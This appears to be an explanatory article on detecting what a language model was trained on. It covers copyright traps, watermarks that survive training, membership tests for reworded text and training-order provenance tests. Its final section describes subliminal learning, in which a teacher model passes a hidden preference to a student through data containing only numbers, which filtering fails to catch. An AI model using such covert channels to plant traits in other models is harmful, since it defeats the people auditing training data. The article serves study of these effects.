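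A positive result shows that the model learned from text derived from the marked pages, but it doesn't show how the company got that text. Another site may have copied the pages along with their hidden code. If the website gives each licensed customer a copy with a different code, it can find out whose copy reached the model.

### How much repetition a trap needs

The calculation limits false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will remember the string. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) planted invented passages in 7,500 public-domain books, which then went into the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model along with about three trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of other text. Short and medium-length passages repeated 100 times left no detectable trace, but passages of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times could be detected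 with an AUC of 0.748.

Repeating a 100-token passage 1,000 times adds 100,000 tokens, which would double the length of the average book in the experiment. With an AUC of 0.748, a planted passage would rank about 250th among 1,000 candidates on average, so one such trap proves almost nothing. But across 20 traps in different books, chance would produce an average rank that high less than once in 10,000 tries. The AUC was higher for unusual wording, rising from about 0.65 for the most predictable passages to 0.8 for the least predictable.

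Developers often delete repeated passages from their data, which would remove these traps. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ slightly from one another, but states that a determined developer could still find and delete them.

Sometimes the owner of a text can get the model to reproduce it. Zhang and colleagues accept this as sound evidence that the model was trained on the text if the passage is long and unusual and the prompt didn't supply it, because a model would almost never write such a passage by chance.

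### Watermarks that survive training

Unlike a trap, which sits in one passage, a watermark is spread thinly through the text. In a common scheme, a program uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then chooses wording with slightly more green words than usual. A model trained on the text may also produce more green words than usual.

The owner can then count green words in the model's output. Suppose half of all words are green by chance. In 10,000 words, the green share would typically differ from 50% by about half a percentage point. A share of 52% would therefore be strong evidence, provided the words are roughly independent and the unmarked model does not already produce green words more than half the time.

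*Leave No TRACE* (2025) makes this test more sensitive by scoring only the places where several next words are about equally plausible. A learned preference can affect the choice between "tasty" and "delicious", but it hardly affects the word after "happy birthday to". *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) uses pairs of words. A secret key selects some pairs from a longer list, and the test compares how often the two words in a pair occur together in the model's output for selected and unselected pairs. The unselected pairs serve the same purpose as the website's 999 unused strings.

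The main difficulty is getting enough marked text into the training data. Zhang and colleagues cite research that detected a watermark when only 5% of the training text carried it. An owner's data could easily make up that share of a small dataset for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), but hardly any owner has enough text to do the same for a large model's original training data.

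*Perturb Your Data* (2025) tested watermarks on a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. At a threshold with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false positive, its test detected every marked dataset the model had trained on and none in the original model. *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (2026) compares models trained on marked text with models trained on the same text without the marks. Zhang and colleagues consider this comparison impossible for outsiders to make with commercial models, but it is feasible here because the model has only 1.7 billion parameters. Outsiders have to assume that results from small models also hold for the largest current ones.

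### Searching for laundered text

Most owners never put a mark in their texts, and rewriting those texts before training can defeat the ordinary loss test. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on rewritten Wikipedia articles instead of the originals, the test's AUC fell from 1.000 to 0.539, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Their remedy is to reword the originals in a similar way before testing them. The owner doesn't know what style the company used, so the method searches for one in three steps:

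1. It starts with 23 kinds of writing, such as news reports, interviews and recipes. A separate language model rewrites a few opening sentences in each style, and the suspect model continues them. If the suspect model is especially confident after openings in one style, it may have trained on similar text.
2. For the five most promising styles, the separate model rewrites all the suspected texts and all the texts known to be unseen. The method keeps the style that best separates the two sets.
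3. It compares its rewrites with the suspect model's own continuations, and uses the differences to adjust the instructions for rewriting. It keeps a change only if the separation improves.

Both sets always get the same treatment, so style alone can't separate them. The table shows how the search affected the loss test. Each figure is an average over ten rewriting methods that were not on the list of 23.

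| Model and texts | AUC before the search | AUC after | Caught before, at 5% false positives | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, Wikipedia | 0.627 | 0.755 | 9.2% | 22.9% |
| Llama 2, Wikipedia | 0.645 | 0.736 | 11.1% | 26.9% |
| Falcon, Wikipedia | 0.644 | 0.712 | 11.5% | 20.2% |
| Pythia, general web pages | 0.584 | 0.673 | 7.2% | 13.0% |
| Pythia, Hacker News discussions | 0.542 | 0.627 | 6.3% | 8.7% |

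The search can improve detection even when it selects the wrong style. In one test, Pythia had trained on articles rewritten as news reports, and the search selected lists of questions and answers. The average AUC of the five detectors still rose from 0.793 to 0.904. The method also raised the loss test's AUC from 0.687 to 0.751 when people had done the rewriting.

A search that keeps whatever best separates the two sets could find a difference by luck. Li and colleagues checked for this with a Pythia model that had not trained on the suspected texts in any form, and the AUCs after the search were all between 0.44 and 0.50. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one model and two collections. An owner could guard against luck by searching with half of the texts and testing on the other half.

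Even after the search, the loss test missed about three quarters or more of the laundered texts, so its result for any one text is weak evidence. Results for a whole collection can be much stronger evidence. If the test flagged 23 of 100 suspected texts but only 5 of 100 comparable unseen texts, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

More seriously, the experiment made memorization easy. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each model on only 100 texts, with 30 passes through them. A large model trained once on a reworded article among trillions of words will memorize far less of it. The method also needs a set of unseen texts that match the suspected ones in date and topic, so Duan and colleagues' objection still applies.

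Owners who plan ahead can plant marks in their text that survive rewording. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) tests several kinds, including unusual associations between topics. After a model paraphrased all the marked text, only 31% of the marks survived, but the AUC fell just from 0.902 to 0.864. Associations can survive because a paraphrase of "lattice-based attribution is a method in network security" will still connect the two topics. But a meaningful mark can mislead readers who take it as fact. If they repeat it elsewhere, it also stops being good evidence that a model trained on the owner's text, because the model could have learned it from them.

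### The order of the training data

Developers usually shuffle their data before training, and the random order serves as a mark that they don't have to plant. Models remember what they saw late in training slightly better than what they saw early. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use this order effect to test whether one model derives from another. The title refers to a palimpsest, a parchment that still shows traces of earlier writing beneath the later text.

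Suppose a developer suspects that a rival's chatbot is a modified copy of its own model. Let tᵢ be the position of text i in the developer's training run. The test computes

ρ = rank correlation between tᵢ and [log P(text i | rival's model) − log P(text i | unrelated model)]

Subtracting the unrelated model's figure corrects for some texts being easier to predict than others. If the rival's model is independent, ρ should be close to zero, even if the rival trained on the same texts in a different order. Differences in date or topic can't cause a false alarm, because shuffling spreads every date and topic evenly through the training run.

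The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. With a million texts, a correlation of 0.01 is about ten standard errors from zero.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that others had made from Pythia and OLMo models by further training or by averaging several versions. In all but six cases, the chance of an independent model giving a result at least as strong was at most 1 in 100 million. Three of the weakest results came from small models whose further training had badly damaged their ability to predict ordinary text.

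The test also exposed a false dataset record. According to its documentation, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters was trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates. But its losses follow the order of the version with duplicates, and an unrelated model would match that order so well only about once in 10⁶⁰ tries. Duan and colleagues had already noticed that, at each stage of training, this model showed almost no trace of the texts it had supposedly just seen. A wrong label would explain this, since they would have been looking for the wrong texts.

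If the developer has only some text that the rival's model wrote, the test is harder. One version counts phrases that the text shares with early and late training data, but it needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another repeats the last part of the original model's training on reshuffled data, then checks whether the text fits the original model better than it fits the retrained copies. With two retrained copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 640 tokens were typically enough for a result that chance would produce about once in 700 tries. Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute.

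Either way, the tester needs the order of the original training data, which most developers keep private. Developers can run the test themselves, and Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could let outsiders check the result by disclosing the order of just one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

The derived models in the main test all started from the original's parameters, so the results don't show whether the test would detect distillation, which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of. But the results are better evidence of copying than a family tree based on models' outputs, because Kuditipudi and colleagues found that two independent models trained on similar data can resemble each other more than a model resembles its own derivative.

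### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also pick up a trait from its teacher through data that shows no sign of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment and repeat it with open models:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
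2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student model on the remaining 10,000 answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but less consistently in open ones. Nief and colleagues think that it depends on LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original table of parameters, W₀, unchanged and learns a small addition to it:

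W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

B and A are narrow tables, r is their width (the "rank"), and α sets the strength of the addition. At a very low or very high rank, the trait transferred weakly or not at all. When the researchers adjusted all the parameters instead, the effect disappeared.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. Without fine-tuning, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

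These results show that the effect is fragile in the open models Nief and colleagues tested. It is still unclear whether the effect is always an artifact of LoRA, because it also appeared consistently in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes them.

A buyer of such data could read all 10,000 answers and find only numbers. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that methods for tracing a model's behaviour to particular training examples do not reliably filter out the effect. The student's preference for cats would not identify the teacher, because many models share it. The buyer would need a record of which model wrote the numbers and what instructions it had. Chang and Zhu found in their audit that even a company that generates its own data may not keep the exact version of the model or the instructions.
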